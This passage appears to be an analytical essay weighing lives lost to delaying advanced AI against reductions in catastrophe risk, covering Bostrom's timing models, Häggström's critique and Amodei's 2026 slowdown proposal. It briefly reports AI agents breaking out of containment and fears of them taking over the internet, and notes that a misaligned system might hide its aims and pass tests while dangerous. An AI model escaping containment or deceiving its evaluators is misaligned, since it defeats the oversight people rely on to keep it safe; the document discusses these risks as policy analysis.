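A delay gives ordinary medicine more time to find the same cures. If medicine would prevent a fifth of the deaths by 2040 without advanced AI, the number of lives lost to a year's delay falls to about 50 million.

| What advanced AI would do | Lives lost to a year's delay | Reduction in catastrophe probability that makes up for it |
|---|---|---|
| Prevent every death at once | 62 million | 0.75 points |
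| Prevent half of all deaths at once | 31 million | 0.37 points |
| Prevent every death, starting ten years after it arrives | 62 million | 0.75 points |
| The same, but ordinary medicine would by then prevent a fifth | 50 million | 0.60 points |

The benefit of delay is just as uncertain. A one-year delay would save an expected 166 million lives if it reduced the danger by two percentage points, as campaigners might hope, but only about 42 million if it reduced the danger by half a point. The smaller figure would justify the delay if AI would have prevented half of that year's deaths, but not if it would have prevented all of them.

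Counting deaths also treats all deaths as equal losses. That is fair if AI ends ageing, since an old person who dies just before the cure then loses as much as a young one. But if the cures would give people ten more years on average, and a catastrophe would take forty, a year's delay needs to reduce the risk of catastrophe by only a quarter as much, or about 0.19 percentage points, to save as many years of life as it loses.

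Someone who discounts the risk that AI will kill everyone may oppose a delay he would otherwise favour. About 0.75% of the world's population dies each year, so if AI would prevent every death, a one-year delay saves lives on balance only if it lowers the risk by more than 0.75 percentage points. Suppose a year of safety work would remove a tenth of the risk. Someone who puts the risk at 10% expects a reduction of one point and should favour the delay. If hope has lowered his estimate to 3%, he expects a reduction of only 0.3 points and should oppose it. Someone whose estimate is below 0.75% should oppose the delay even if it would make AI perfectly safe.

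### A ten-year pause

*Guys I might be an e/acc*, a forum post whose title refers to effective accelerationism, does a similar calculation for a longer pause. The writer had mostly agreed with *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* and wanted to know whether that meant supporting a pause. The post assumes that 60 million people die each year until AGI arrives, that an aligned AGI then abolishes death, and that a ten-year pause would cut the probability of catastrophe from 10% to 5%. On these assumptions, 600 million people would die during the pause and the lower risk would save an expected 400 million (5% of 8 billion), for a net loss of 200 million lives.

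The answer depends heavily on the assumptions. If AGI only halved the death rate, the ten-year pause would lose 300 million lives but save 400 million, a net gain of 100 million. If a six-year pause reduced the risk as much as a ten-year one, it would lose 360 million lives, for a net gain of 40 million. The writer was "extremely weakly against" a pause in the end and thought the main lesson was how uncertain the answer is.

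One reader pointed out a deeper problem, which is that any calculation that counts only deaths ignores how long people live. If extinction were certain and a pause only delayed it by ten years, the calculation would include 600 million extra deaths but leave out the ten extra years that billions of people would enjoy. Most people would gladly take those years. The flaw matters more the more likely one thinks a catastrophe is.

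### Amodei's proposal

In September 2026 Amodei, the head of a leading AI company, asked for a slowdown in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). He began with the harm that delay can do. His father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later, and he survived an early cancer that nobody could have treated fifty years ago. He still expected AI to bring cures soon, but he wanted companies to improve their models more slowly so that safety work could keep up.

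Amodei's reasons were that AI had begun to speed up its own development and that OpenAI's agents had broken out of containment in July. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group of agents could take over the whole internet. His plan was to place outside evaluators inside each company, then set common limits for companies in democratic countries, and then try to reach an agreement with authoritarian governments. Anthropic immediately committed to the outside evaluators. Amodei stressed that companies would continue to train new models.

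He also explained why he had seen little point in the pause proposed in 2023. Models then were too weak to deceive anyone or act on their own, so studying them for clues to alignment was like studying bacteria to learn human psychology. Today's models can teach researchers a great deal, and he thought that "an extra year or two" could greatly reduce the risk.

If a two-year pause delayed every cure by two years, it would lead to up to 124 million deaths. To offset them, it would have to lower the probability of catastrophe by 1.5 percentage points, and the main dispute is whether it could. Two forum writers give similar estimates of the danger from AI but disagree about what a pause would achieve. One, who favours speed, puts the chance that AI wipes out humanity within 30 years at about 4% and doubts that a pause would reduce it much, because researchers learn about safety by watching systems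 in use. The other puts the chance at about 6% and thinks a well-timed two-year pause could cut the danger of losing control by a third or a half. If the danger of extinction fell in proportion, it would drop by two or three points, which is more than enough. The same proportional cut from 4% would be between 1.3 and 2 points, which is close to break-even.

Amodei is also a counterexample, though a weak one, to the idea that people with a personal reason to want cures will want AI at any speed. Doctors have already treated his cancer, and as the head of an AI company he may have commercial reasons for wanting his rivals to slow down. He still seems hopeful about medicine. Open Magazine's *Can AI Deliver 100 Years of Medical Progress in 10?*, from November, reports that he thinks it can, and that he still warns of misuse, economic disruption and loss of control.

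### Would patients suffer?

Most of Amodei's rivals supported his plan, including Altman, Musk and Hassabis, according to Alberto in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. President Donald Trump rejected it, saying "whoever wins AI wins", and China's Global Times called it an attempt to hold China back. Both objections were about power and did not mention patients.

Townhall, a conservative American site, published a reply to Amodei's proposal, warning that a slowdown would delay diagnoses and keep useful tools from people who want them. As its writer points out, the US Food and Drug Administration had authorised 1,614 medical devices that use AI by June 2026, and it has since authorised another that spots heart attacks the usual criteria miss. But Amodei proposed slowing the improvement of the most powerful general models, so doctors could keep using all of those devices.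 The writer also complains that people lump very different technologies together as "AI". That is a good reason to exempt medical tools from a slowdown, but it does little to support the article's conclusion, "Don't slow down AI."

The article's strongest evidence is an OpenAI case study in which scientists used a general-purpose frontier model to look for new antibiotics. If general models are becoming the best tools for finding drugs, slowing them slows medicine, even with an exemption for specialised devices.

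Yudkowsky and Soares think patients would do better without the race to build superintelligence. In *But what about the benefits of smarter-than-human AI?*, a page he wrote with Soares, Yudkowsky agrees that if superintelligence were safe, delaying it would lead to more deaths. But they expect it to kill "exactly the same people" it is supposed to save, so they think a delay would cause no extra deaths. They recommend three other routes to a cure: ordinary research on treatments such as gene therapy and cancer vaccines, AI built only for medicine, and preserving the brains of the dead until someone can revive them.

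Their claim that delay does no harm will persuade only readers who already think catastrophe is nearly certain. The other ways of saving lives matter however likely catastrophe is, because delay adds only the deaths that nothing but superintelligence would have prevented. Research and narrow AI can reduce that number, though nobody knows by how much. Brain preservation is a much weaker consolation, since nobody has ever revived a preserved brain.

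The calculations above also leave out disasters that fall short of killing everyone. *‘I told you so’ will be too late*, a Financial Times column republished in The Irish Times, argues that we needn't fear extinction to want a slowdown, because rogue agents taking over much of the internet would be bad enough. If a delay would also prevent such disasters, it needn't reduce the risk of extinction as much to be worthwhile. The columnist suspects that the companies may want a cosy cartel, and he doesn't expect a slowdown to happen, but he backs one because he thinks it is rational to go slowly when risks are unknown, perhaps huge and hard to contain.

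### Could a pause become permanent?

The arithmetic assumes that a one-year pause would last only a year, which many opponents doubt. To enforce a pause, governments would need to monitor the world's supply of advanced chips, and officials might not give up that power afterward. Some opponents fear this would lead to a lasting global tyranny, which they regard as a catastrophe in itself. Others fear that a pause on AI would in practice hold back technology in general, including technology humanity will need to survive its other problems.

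Even a small chance of this adds a lot to the expected cost. Suppose that a one-year pause has a 5% chance of lasting fifty years. Its expected length is then

0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × 50 = 3.45 years,

and it would have to lower the catastrophe probability by about 2.6 points to be worthwhile, where 0.75 would have been enough. The 5% is invented, and the result is probably too high, because ordinary medicine would improve over fifty years and safety research would have much longer to succeed. But a person who thinks AI quite dangerous can reasonably oppose a pause for this reason.

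Some past precautions were brief, while others have been blamed for serious harm. Biologists lifted most of their 1974 pause on joining DNA within months. Andreessen points instead to nuclear power, and blames the precautionary principle for holding it back, which he calls perhaps the most catastrophic mistake in Western society in his lifetime.

Supporters of delay usually say they want it to be temporary. The campaigner Kat Woods told the podcast Clearer Thinking that people should build superintelligence once they know how to do it safely. Katja Grace, who led the survey of AI researchers discussed earlier, made a similar argument in *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022). Some people who fear a machine that will destroy humanity want to build a safer one first, but Grace thought it no less obvious to consider not building such machines, "at least while the degree of their apocalyptic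 tendencies is ambiguous".

On that view, a delay ends when people understand the danger well enough. Its supporters therefore aren't trying to stop AI for ever, but they might do so by accident. If nobody can ever show that superintelligence is safe, a pause that waits for proof will never end. Supporters can reply that people can lift a pause that has gone on too long but can't reverse an extinction. That is a strong argument for protecting future generations, but it doesn't help the people accelerationists are counting, who are alive now and would die before the pause ended.

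Some people who wanted a pause have also come to doubt the idea. *Misaligned Incentives in Pause Scenarios* recounts a conversation with an AI researcher that left its author, who had advocated a pause, more wary of one. Amodei's plan partly avoids the problem of deciding when to restart, because nothing stops. Sarah Hastings-Woodhouse, who used to work at the British government's AI Security Institute, discussed a similar idea with the podcaster Liron Shapira in October, under the heading "Build the Speed Dial, Not the Pause Button".

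Other proposals go further. Shapira's *AI Has Become Profoundly WEIRD, But Is Anyone Noticing?* links to a New York Times article of 20 September in which Ezra Klein called for a ban on AI that improves itself, and to a response by the economist Tyler Cowen two days later. PauseAI's British branch planned a march in London for 21 November. Shapira notes in *Sophie & Jess from Artificial Insanity* that by December campaigners could cite the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, a bill from Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar. The worry about permanence applies more strongly to a ban than to Amodei's plan.

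### Who could be discounting the danger?

Some of the people who oppose a slowdown think that AI is very dangerous. The author of *Guys I might be an e/acc* puts the catastrophe probability at 10%. Michael Vassar, a former president of the Singularity Institute, goes higher. Shapira, in *Michael Vassar Says Rationalists Are DOOMING the World*, reports that Vassar puts it in the tens of percent by 2050 and nevertheless calls people who campaign for a pause "bad people". One can accuse someone like this of accepting too much risk, or of underrating what a pause would achieve. It is much harder to accuse them of ignoring the danger. (Their figures might still be lower than the evidence warrants, but so might anyone's.)

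Yudkowsky and Soares also distinguish between people who don't believe a rogue superintelligence would kill us and people who accept that it probably would but gamble anyway, which they call madness. They describe people who would risk everyone's life for their own immortality as villains. This moral charge assumes that those people know the odds.

Andreessen can't be accepting a large risk, because he doesn't admit that there is one. He lists "existential risk" among the names of a "demoralization campaign" against technology and promises to show worried people that their fears are "unwarranted". His manifesto offers a general faith that people will always be the masters of technology, and that more technology can solve any material problem. Those beliefs would apply equally to any invention, however dangerous, so they aren't evidence that AI is safe. He could well be discounting the danger,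 but hope may not be the reason, since he also has money in the industry and may have other arguments for thinking AI safe.

People who mention the danger and then leave it out of their reasoning are the hardest to judge. The Blaze's *America doesn’t need Dario Amodei’s permission to build* (2026) grants that AI poses "real risks" but doesn't say how large they are. Its main evidence against Amodei's warning is that OpenAI, where he was then research director, held back its GPT-2 model in 2019 and nothing terrible followed. But the company had feared fake news, impersonation and spam, and a false alarm about those harms is weak evidence about whether people can control a far more capable system. The article's demand for specific evidence before governments restrict an industry is more reasonable.

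One could ask someone who opposes a year's delay how much it would have to lower the probability of catastrophe before they would support it. Someone who has weighed the danger should be able to give a rough figure, such as half a percentage point or five. A person who says no reduction would be enough either objects to the delay for another reason, such as liberty, or gives the danger no weight.

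## How much risk is a longer life worth?

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) calculates how much danger people might accept by comparing how long they can expect to live with and without advanced AI. He argues that humanity is like a patient with severe heart disease who must decide whether to have a dangerous operation and how long to wait for a better surgeon. He rejects the common comparison to Russian roulette because someone who refuses to play goes home safe, whereas everyone now alive will die within decades if nothing changes. In this paper he takes the person-affecting view, which counts only people who already exist.

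### Now or never

In the simplest version of the model, people can launch a superintelligence today or never. Without it, the average person has about 40 years left. If the launch goes well, Bostrom assumes, new medicine gives everyone the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07% a year. People would still have fatal accidents, but at that rate they would live another 1,400 years on average. If the launch has a probability x of killing everyone at once, it raises life expectancy when

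(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40, which is the same as x < 1 − 40/1,400 ≈ 97%.

This is the rule G / (G + L) from the earlier example of the healthy woman and the sick man, with 1,360 years to gain and 40 to lose. If AI adds only 20 years to people's lives, the limit drops to 20 / (20 + 40), or one third.

AI might also make each year better. Let m₀ be the yearly death rate before the launch and m₁ the rate after it. At a constant death rate m, people live another 1/m years on average. Let q₀ and q₁ stand for how good a year of life is before and after. The launch then raises quality-adjusted life expectancy when

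(1 − x) × q₁/m₁ > q₀/m₀, which is the same as x < 1 − (q₀ × m₁)/(q₁ × m₀).

If AI adds only 20 years but makes life twice as good, the limit rises from one third to two thirds. If it makes life ten times as good, the limit is 93%.

The 97% figure depends on the assumed lifespan of 1,400 years, and a lifespan of 14,000 years would raise it to 99.7%. When a reader took the figure to mean that a 97% danger was acceptable, Bostrom answered that the simple model shows only the conditions under which a launch raises life expectancy, and that it ignores much that matters. The model also leaves out the option of launching later, when the danger may be smaller.

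### Waiting for a safer launch

Suppose a launch today would have a 50% chance of killing everyone, and safety research removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year. Waiting a year lowers the risk by five percentage points, but some people die during that year. Bostrom assumes that people have 40 years left on average and that 2.5% of them die each year. Those people would have had a 50% chance of dying in a launch today anyway, so the expected loss from waiting is about 1.25% of people. That is much less than the five-point reduction in risk, so waiting is clearly better.

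The balance shifts as the danger falls. At 19%, another year lowers the risk by only 1.9 points, while about 2% of people die who would have survived a launch. That is the time to stop waiting. In general, the best moment to launch is when the danger has fallen to

p* = (m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + r),

where r is the rate of safety progress (about 0.105 if research removes 10% of the danger a year). Someone who starts at 50% should wait 9.4 years to reach this level, and someone who starts at 20% should wait eight months. Anyone who starts below it should launch at once. The delays in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* include these:

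| Danger removed each year | Starting at 5% | Starting at 20% | Starting at 50% | Starting at 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | None | None | None | 14.3 years |
| 10% | None | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

Very slow and very fast progress in safety research can both favour launching advanced AI early. If the research achieves almost nothing, people die during a delay that barely reduces the risk. If it works very quickly, only a short delay is needed.

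These delays are probably too short. Bostrom assumes a constant death rate of 2.5% a year, which gives the right average lifespan, but only about 0.75% of people now die each year, because most are still far from old age. A year of waiting therefore means less than a third as many deaths as he assumes, at least at first. If we put today's death rate into his formula, an immediate launch is best only when the danger is below about 6%, not 19%. If the danger starts at 20%, the best delay is then several years rather than eight months.

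### Are later years worth as much?

So far, a year of life in the distant future has counted as much as a year now. If future years are discounted at 3% a year, a year of life a century from now counts only about a twentieth as much. An expected 1,400 years is then worth about 33 years at full value, and an expected 40 years about 18. The highest acceptable risk for launching now rather than never drops from 97% to about 44% (1 − 18/33, calculated with unrounded values). Even an endless life would raise it only to about 45%, so the guess of 1,400 years then hardly affects the result.

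Bostrom then assumes that life after the launch is twice as good, which makes people more willing to hurry. He also considers that extra years may matter less to someone who already has many. Few people would toss a coin to decide between doubling their remaining life and dying immediately. In his middle case, based on research in health economics, a life twice as long is worth only 1.67 times as much, so the coin toss is a bad bet. But the research concerns ordinary human lifespans, and nobody knows how people would value more years after the first 800.

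The next table adds these assumptions one at a time, with safety research removing 10% of the danger a year. The limits in the second column follow from his formulas.

| Assumptions | Limit, now or never | Delay from 20% danger | Delay from 50% danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,400 years, all counted equally | 97% | 8 months | 9.4 years |
| With 3% time discounting | 44% | 2.6 years | 11.3 years |
| And life twice as good | 72% | None | 6.7 years |
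| And extra years worth less and less | 61% | 1.1 years | 8.4 years |

The limits vary widely, but the delays vary less. In every row, someone who thinks the danger is 50% should wait years, and someone who thinks it is 20% should wait at most two or three.

### A pause once AGI exists

Bostrom expects safety research to advance fastest just after someone builds AGI, because researchers can then test the real system and use it to help with their work. In a typical scenario in his model, the risk falls at a rate of 70% a year for about four months, then by 25% over the next year, and more slowly after that. If AGI were ready today and carried a 20% risk, the risk would fall to about 14% after the first four months and 10% after 1.3 years, which is the best time to launch in the model. If the risk started at 50%, the best time to launch would also be after 1.3 years, when the risk would still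 be 26%.

On these assumptions, time before AGI exists is worth less because safety research is slower then. In a case where AGI is five years away, the danger is 20%, and safety work removes only 5% of that danger a year until AGI arrives, people should build AGI immediately if they could, and then pause for 1.3 years. Bostrom sums up his advice as "swift to harbor, slow to berth", meaning that people should develop AGI quickly and then pause.

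This advice depends on a guess about when research will go fastest, for which he gives reasons but no measurements. Amodei, by contrast, thinks researchers can already learn a great deal from today's AI systems. In the model, all the danger also comes at launch. But the July break-out by OpenAI's agents suggests that an AI can do harm while its makers are still trying to contain it, and a powerful AGI might not stay contained for a year.

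Tests could improve on a pause of fixed length. In a further version of the model in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, nobody knows at first where the danger lies between 1% and 99%, but more dangerous systems fail tests more often. People launch a system after it passes enough tests and keep working on it after failures. In one scenario, testing lengthens the average wait from 1.5 to 3 years and cuts the average danger at launch from 15% to 11.5%. In another, it shortens the wait from 6.3 to 4.2 years but slightly raises the risk.

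Real tests may be misleading in a way that the model's crude tests are not. In *Full speed ahead!*, a critique of Bostrom and Amodei, the mathematician Olle Häggström warns that a misaligned superintelligence might hide its aims or its intelligence. A system that recognised a test could pass it and still be dangerous.

Better ordinary medicine would be a reason to pause for longer, since fewer people would die in the meantime. In the scenario where AGI is ready today with a 50% risk, the best pause grows from 1.3 to 6.3 years if the death rate falls at once to the level Bostrom expects from superintelligence. Some readers complained that he models safety research in great detail but never estimates how likely such medical progress is, and that he ignores preserving the dead through cryonics. He agreed that progress in either would justify longer delays, but pointed out that medicine against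 ageing had advanced slowly and that very few people sign up for cryonics.

### Why the old, the ill and the poor should want speed

Averages hide a conflict of interest. With safety research removing 10% of the danger a year, someone with 40 years left should want an immediate launch if the danger is below 19%. If we put other life expectancies into the same formula, the threshold is 11% for someone with 70 years left and 82% for someone with two. Someone with two years left can't afford to wait for a safer launch, and loses little if this one fails. (All this assumes that the cures arrive with the AI.)

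People who are poor or miserable also have less to lose, because the years they would be risking are worse than they could be. If AI would add 20 years, someone whose life is already as good as AI could make it should accept a risk of up to 33%, while someone whose life would become ten times better should accept up to 93%.

Bostrom adds that many people think governments should give extra weight to the worst off, a view philosophers call prioritarianism. Since the old, the ill and the poor tend to gain from speed, giving them more weight shortens the best delay. People in poor countries have fewer years left on average than people in rich countries, even though they are younger on average.

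One could argue that the old are not badly off, because they have already had their share of life and years beyond about seventy add little. On that view, the young have the stronger claim and the best delay is much longer. Bostrom thinks this confuses old age with the illness and loneliness that now come with it. He cites the study by Tsevat and colleagues, in which most of the very old patients wanted to keep nearly all their remaining time.

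Love for relatives makes little difference to his results. A grandmother may want to wait for her grandchildren's sake, but they may want to hurry for hers, and he thinks the two preferences roughly cancel out.

He is describing people's interests, which can differ from their opinions. In the survey by Brauner and colleagues, for example, older people were warier of AI than younger ones.

### Getting richer and living longer

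Hopes for abundance justify much less risk than hopes for a longer life. The economist Charles Jones studied both in "The A.I. Dilemma" (2024). As Bostrom summarises it, a planner must decide how many years to use AI that speeds up economic growth but carries the same risk of human extinction each year. The answer depends heavily on how quickly the value of extra consumption falls as people get richer. The planner should accept a much larger total risk if AI also lowers death rates.

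This danger accumulates, unlike the one in Bostrom's model, which comes only once. At an invented rate of 1% a year, the chance of extinction reaches about 10% after ten years and 33% after forty. As people grow richer, another year of growth adds less to their welfare but puts just as many lives at risk, so at some point the planner should stop.

We can see the difference between money and years with the now-or-never rule. If AI would make the rest of people's lives V times as valuable, they should accept a risk of up to 1 − 1/V. Suppose that doubling everyone's income makes life 10% better. Further doublings might each add the same amount again, or each might add only half as much as the one before. (These percentages are invented and are not from Jones.)

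| What AI does to incomes | Limit if each doubling adds the same | Limit if each adds half as much as the last |
|---|---|---|
| Doubles them | 9% | 9% |
| Raises them 16-fold | 29% | 16% |
| Raises them 1,000-fold | 50% | 17% |

In the last column, no amount of wealth would justify a risk above 17%, but doubling people's remaining years without otherwise improving their lives would justify a risk of 50%, and 1,400 years would justify 97%.

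Extra income can only improve the days a person already has. A man who has eaten well gets little from a second dinner that evening, but he would enjoy another the next day if he were still alive. This also explains an older finding by Jones and Robert Hall, which Bostrom mentions, that societies spend a larger share of their income on health as they get richer. Their members already have most of what money can buy and want more time to enjoy it.

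The contrast is weaker for the poor, because doubling a very low income may improve life by far more than 10%, and it would disappear if extra years lost their value as quickly as extra income does. But for people who already live comfortably, the "radical abundance" that Hassabis foresees is a poor reason to accept a large risk of extinction, and the case for accepting one depends almost entirely on medical advances.

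### What about people not yet born?

Bostrom reached a very different conclusion in "Astronomical Waste" (2003), where he took the impersonal view and counted possible future people too. He argued that delaying technology means an enormous number of possible lives are never lived, but that even a very long delay can be worthwhile if it makes extinction less likely. If humanity could flourish for a billion years, a year's delay loses a billionth of that future, while lowering the risk of extinction by one percentage point saves a hundredth of it. One point is therefore worth a delay of ten million years. If we count only people alive today, and assume AI would prevent every death, one point is worth a delay of about 16 months at the present death rate.

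Häggström finds it striking that Bostrom, a philosopher known for defending future generations, now leaves them out. He accepts that Bostrom says so openly, but calls the statement "a kind of deniability clause" because it lets Bostrom publish a case for haste and, if anyone objects, disown it as a mere calculation. Häggström thinks researchers are responsible for which questions they answer first, especially if there may be no time to answer the rest.

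In the comments under the online copy of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom says he doesn't consider the person-affecting view correct by itself. He argues that it may be one part of a more complicated ethics, and that philosophers can study the parts one at a time, which is a normal way to do philosophy. But he also says the matching study of the impersonal view might never get done, so readers may only have this half of the analysis.

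Other readers objected that people alive today care about humanity's future, so a model of their interests should include it. Bostrom replied that governments spend far more on current citizens than on people who might live in the distant future. His critics agreed but said that caring less about future people is very different from not minding if there are none.

Even a modest concern for later generations changes the results of Bostrom's first timing model. One reader proposed testing what would happen if people were willing to give up a tenth of their life expectancy for those generations. If the danger starts at 50% and research removes a tenth of what remains each year, people who care only about themselves do best to wait 9.4 years and launch at a danger of 19%. If they gave up a tenth of their life expectancy, they could wait almost 20 years, and the danger would fall to about 6%.

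Another objection is that earlier generations could have used the same reasoning. By the now-or-never rule, people with 40 years left should accept any gamble that gives them more than a 3% chance of another 1,400 years, even if losing it would mean human extinction. If our great-grandparents had taken such a gamble, we would almost certainly never have been born. Someone who holds the person-affecting view strictly can answer that nobody would have existed to miss us, but many people will see that answer as a reason to reject the view.

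### Did anyone ask the patient?

A patient decides for herself whether to have surgery, and Häggström objects that Bostrom's paper doesn't address consent. He thinks a solid majority of the world's population should agree before a company builds superintelligence, though he doesn't demand unanimity, since that would amount to a ban. Bostrom answered a similar complaint from a reader by saying that one can study the consequences of a choice without settling who should make it, just as a doctor can explain the odds and leave the decision to the patient. This is a fair defence of the calculation, but Häggström's objection still applies to anyone who acts on the result without seeking consent.

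People might also reject this trade-off. Häggström guesses, without citing a survey, that the average person would think you were crazy to offer them a thousand-year life in exchange for even a 1% chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030. People may feel differently once death is close, since the cancer patients described earlier accepted harsh treatment for a 1% chance of a cure. Still, most people have never considered living for a thousand years, and it would be odd to tell them that they want it enough to risk everyone's life.

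A reader listed other things the model omits, such as the wish that the world not end and the wish to live in a world one can understand. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* sets the first wish aside, and Bostrom agreed in the comments that it belonged in a separate analysis. On the second, he suggested that AI could explain the world to people, who already depend on many machines and institutions they don't understand.

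### Who gets the extra years?

In the models, everyone gets the same long life if the launch goes well, but the cures might go only to the rich. If one person in ten gets 1,400 years and the rest get their usual 40, average life expectancy after a good launch is 176 years, and the now-or-never limit is 1 − 40/176, or 77%. Yet nine people in ten gain nothing, so for their own sakes they should accept no risk, and the argument that speed helps the poor would be wrong. Bostrom acknowledges that some countries and companies may gain more than others, but his paper sets the question aside.

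Bostrom also notes that the danger in his formula could stand for the share of humanity that dies, instead of the chance that everyone does. A reader pointed out that a plan certain to kill 96% of people and give the other 4% another 1,400 years would then pass the test, because it would raise average life expectancy from 40 years to 56. Bostrom replied to an example of this kind that killing people at random may be wrong in a way that allowing technology to advance is not, and that the inequality of the results also matters. Both points are reasonable, but by making them he concedes that a rise in average life expectancy isn't enough to justify a launch.

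Finally, in the models, death is the worst possible outcome. Bostrom observes that a misaligned superintelligence might not kill everyone, in which case people could accept an even higher chance of misalignment. Several readers pointed out that it might do something worse than killing everyone, or that a few people might use an obedient superintelligence to enslave the rest. If such outcomes are at all likely, the models' limits on acceptable risk are too high. Longer lifespans would also make these outcomes worse, since the victims might suffer for centuries.

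### A convenient argument

These models all take the level of danger as given. Bostrom's arithmetic can therefore make readers willing to accept more risk, but they would be mistaken to conclude from it that AI is safer than they had thought.

People could still use the paper to defend a conclusion they reached by wishing, because evidence determines few of its many parameters. Someone who puts the danger at 20% can justify a delay of 2.6 years or none at all, depending on whether they expect life after the launch to be twice as good. They can also adopt the person-affecting view because it gives the answer they want. In either case, hope would have changed their values or their expectations about the future, but not their estimate of the danger.

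How quickly safety research reduces the danger is a question of fact, but hope could distort people's answers. Someone who wants AI soon has a motive to be pessimistic about the research. If he starts from a danger of 20%, he should wait 2.6 years if he believes that research removes half of it each year, but launch at once if he believes that it removes only 1% a year. People who want speed may therefore be too quick to believe that a pause would achieve nothing.

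Häggström considers Amodei driven by glory and ambition, and fears he will use Bostrom's paper as an excuse to press ahead with AI development. Amodei has since asked the industry to slow down, so this fear has not come true yet, at least in his public statements.

The worst use of the paper would be as a fallback for someone who says the danger is small and, when challenged, adds that AI would be worth it even at 90%. No evidence of danger could then change his mind, just as none could have changed Yudkowsky's in 1997. We could test whether he relies on Bostrom's reasoning by asking how long he would wait if the danger turned out to be 50% instead of 5%. If research removes a tenth of the danger each year, the best launch date in the first timing model is more than nine years later at 50% than at 5%, so he isn't relying on the model if he would still launch tomorrow.

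## Can AI be strong enough to end ageing and still be safe?

Bostrom's calculations assume an AI that can keep people from ageing. No treatment has yet been shown to slow ageing in people, so anyone who expects AI to end it within years must expect AI to become extraordinarily capable. Critics can call it inconsistent to expect this and also dismiss talk of catastrophe because AI is "just a tool". An AI that could end ageing might also be able to outwit the people guarding it.

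In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei writes that the AI that raises concerns for civilisation is the same "powerful AI" whose benefits he described in his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. He means a system that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, can work alone for days or weeks and can run as millions of copies.

### Which beliefs fit together?

How capable AI becomes and whether people can control it are separate questions, and together they give four possible outcomes.

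| The AI people get | Could it end ageing within years? | Could it kill everyone? |
|---|---|---|
| Strong and under control | Yes, if biology allows it | Only if its users misuse it or blunder |
| Strong and out of control | Perhaps, but nobody could make it do so | Yes |
| Limited and under control | Probably not | Unlikely, though it could help someone who tried |
| Limited and out of control | No | Unlikely, because people could probably shut it down |

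It is inconsistent to expect strong AI when thinking about cures but limited AI when thinking about danger. Someone who thinks AI will stay limited can consistently expect that it will neither end ageing nor cause extinction. Someone who expects strong AI can hope for cures and fear that people will lose control of it, as Amodei does, or can expect cures and feel safe, given a reason to think people will stay in control.

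Some people who call AI a tool mean that it has no aims of its own, not that it is weak. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, has proposed building a powerful AI that would explain and predict but never act. Such a system might be both strong and safe, but someone would have to show that its design keeps it safe.

The charge of inconsistency is much weaker against people who fear AI and doubt it will end ageing. An AI could be dangerous long before it could cure old age, because damaging a body is easier than keeping one in repair for centuries, and releasing a virus doesn't require a clinical trial.

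### How hope and danger rise together

Suppose the cures will come only from a strong AI that people control. Then

P(cures) = P(capable) × P(controlled, given capable) × P(cures, given both).

Someone might think there is a 50% chance of AI that capable, an 80% chance of controlling it and a 50% chance that it would then end ageing. These estimates imply a 20% chance (0.5 × 0.8 × 0.5) that AI ends ageing and a 10% chance (0.5 × 0.2) that people build a strong AI and lose control of it. The table shows how both figures change if that person revises one belief.

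| What he now believes | P(cures) | P(strong AI out of control) |
|---|---|---|
| His original figures | 20% | 10% |
| Strong AI is 90% likely, not 50% | 36% | 18% |
| Ageing is easier to cure: 90%, not 50% | 36% | 10% |
| Control is 95% likely, not 80% | 24% | 2.5% |

If an impressive new model makes him more hopeful about living longer, it should make him more worried too. He can become more hopeful without becoming more worried if the good news is about biology, and only better control makes him safer. (Losing control of an AI need not kill everyone, so his catastrophe probability could be lower than the last column. It could also be higher, since people might misuse an AI they control. And a more capable AI may be harder to control, in which case the second row is too optimistic.)

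By the same arithmetic, someone who gives the cures a 60% chance and loss of control only a 1% chance must believe that people would keep control of a strong AI at least 60 times out of 61, or about 98% of the time. That belief may be right, but the argument that AI is only software doesn't support such a high figure.

### Amodei's case for fast cures

In *Machines of Loving Grace*, Dario Amodei predicts that powerful AI would achieve the next 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine in five to ten years. He argues that more than half of progress in biology comes from about one major discovery a year, usually a new way to measure or alter living things. A few researchers make most of these discoveries, often more than one each, which suggests that skill matters more than luck. Many could also have been made sooner. For example, biologists had known since the 1980s about CRISPR,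 part of the immune system of bacteria, but took another 25 years to turn it into a gene-editing tool. Amodei concludes that biology is short of talent, and that AI could make such discoveries at least ten times as often.

He doubts that AI could make discoveries a hundred times as often. Cells grow at their own speed, animal experiments take months, and some discoveries have to wait for others. He adds that clinical trials are slow mainly because most new drugs barely work, so researchers need large studies to detect any benefit. When a treatment works very well, as the COVID-19 vaccines did, approval can take only nine months.

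He guesses that human lifespan could double to about 150 years, since life expectancy nearly doubled in the twentieth century. That might bring many people now alive to longevity escape velocity, though he says there is no guarantee that this is biologically possible. He calls his predictions unrigorous and almost certainly wrong in their details.

Amodei stresses that he has in mind a "virtual biologist" that chooses experiments, directs people or robots to carry them out and invents new methods, not a tool for analysing data. His forecast therefore depends on AI having the independence that makes it difficult to control.

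### Do experiments and trials matter more than he thinks?

Many biologists suspect that the time needed for testing will limit how much AI can speed up medicine. Suppose it takes five years to find a drug and eight to test it. If AI cuts the search to six months, the total falls from 13 years to eight and a half, a welcome saving but far from a tenfold speed-up. Researchers could test many more drugs at once, but each would still take eight years.

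The vaccine comparison is also weak for ageing. Vaccine trials finished quickly because thousands of volunteers were exposed to the virus within months. A trial of a drug meant to add thirty years of life would have to run until its participants grew old. Amodei recognises that ageing "plays out over decades", and hopes AI will develop cell experiments, animal models or simulations that predict what a drug will do in people. Jack Scannell and Jim Bosley calculated in 2016 that modestly improving how well laboratory tests predict a drug's effect on patients can be worth more than testing ten times as many drugs.

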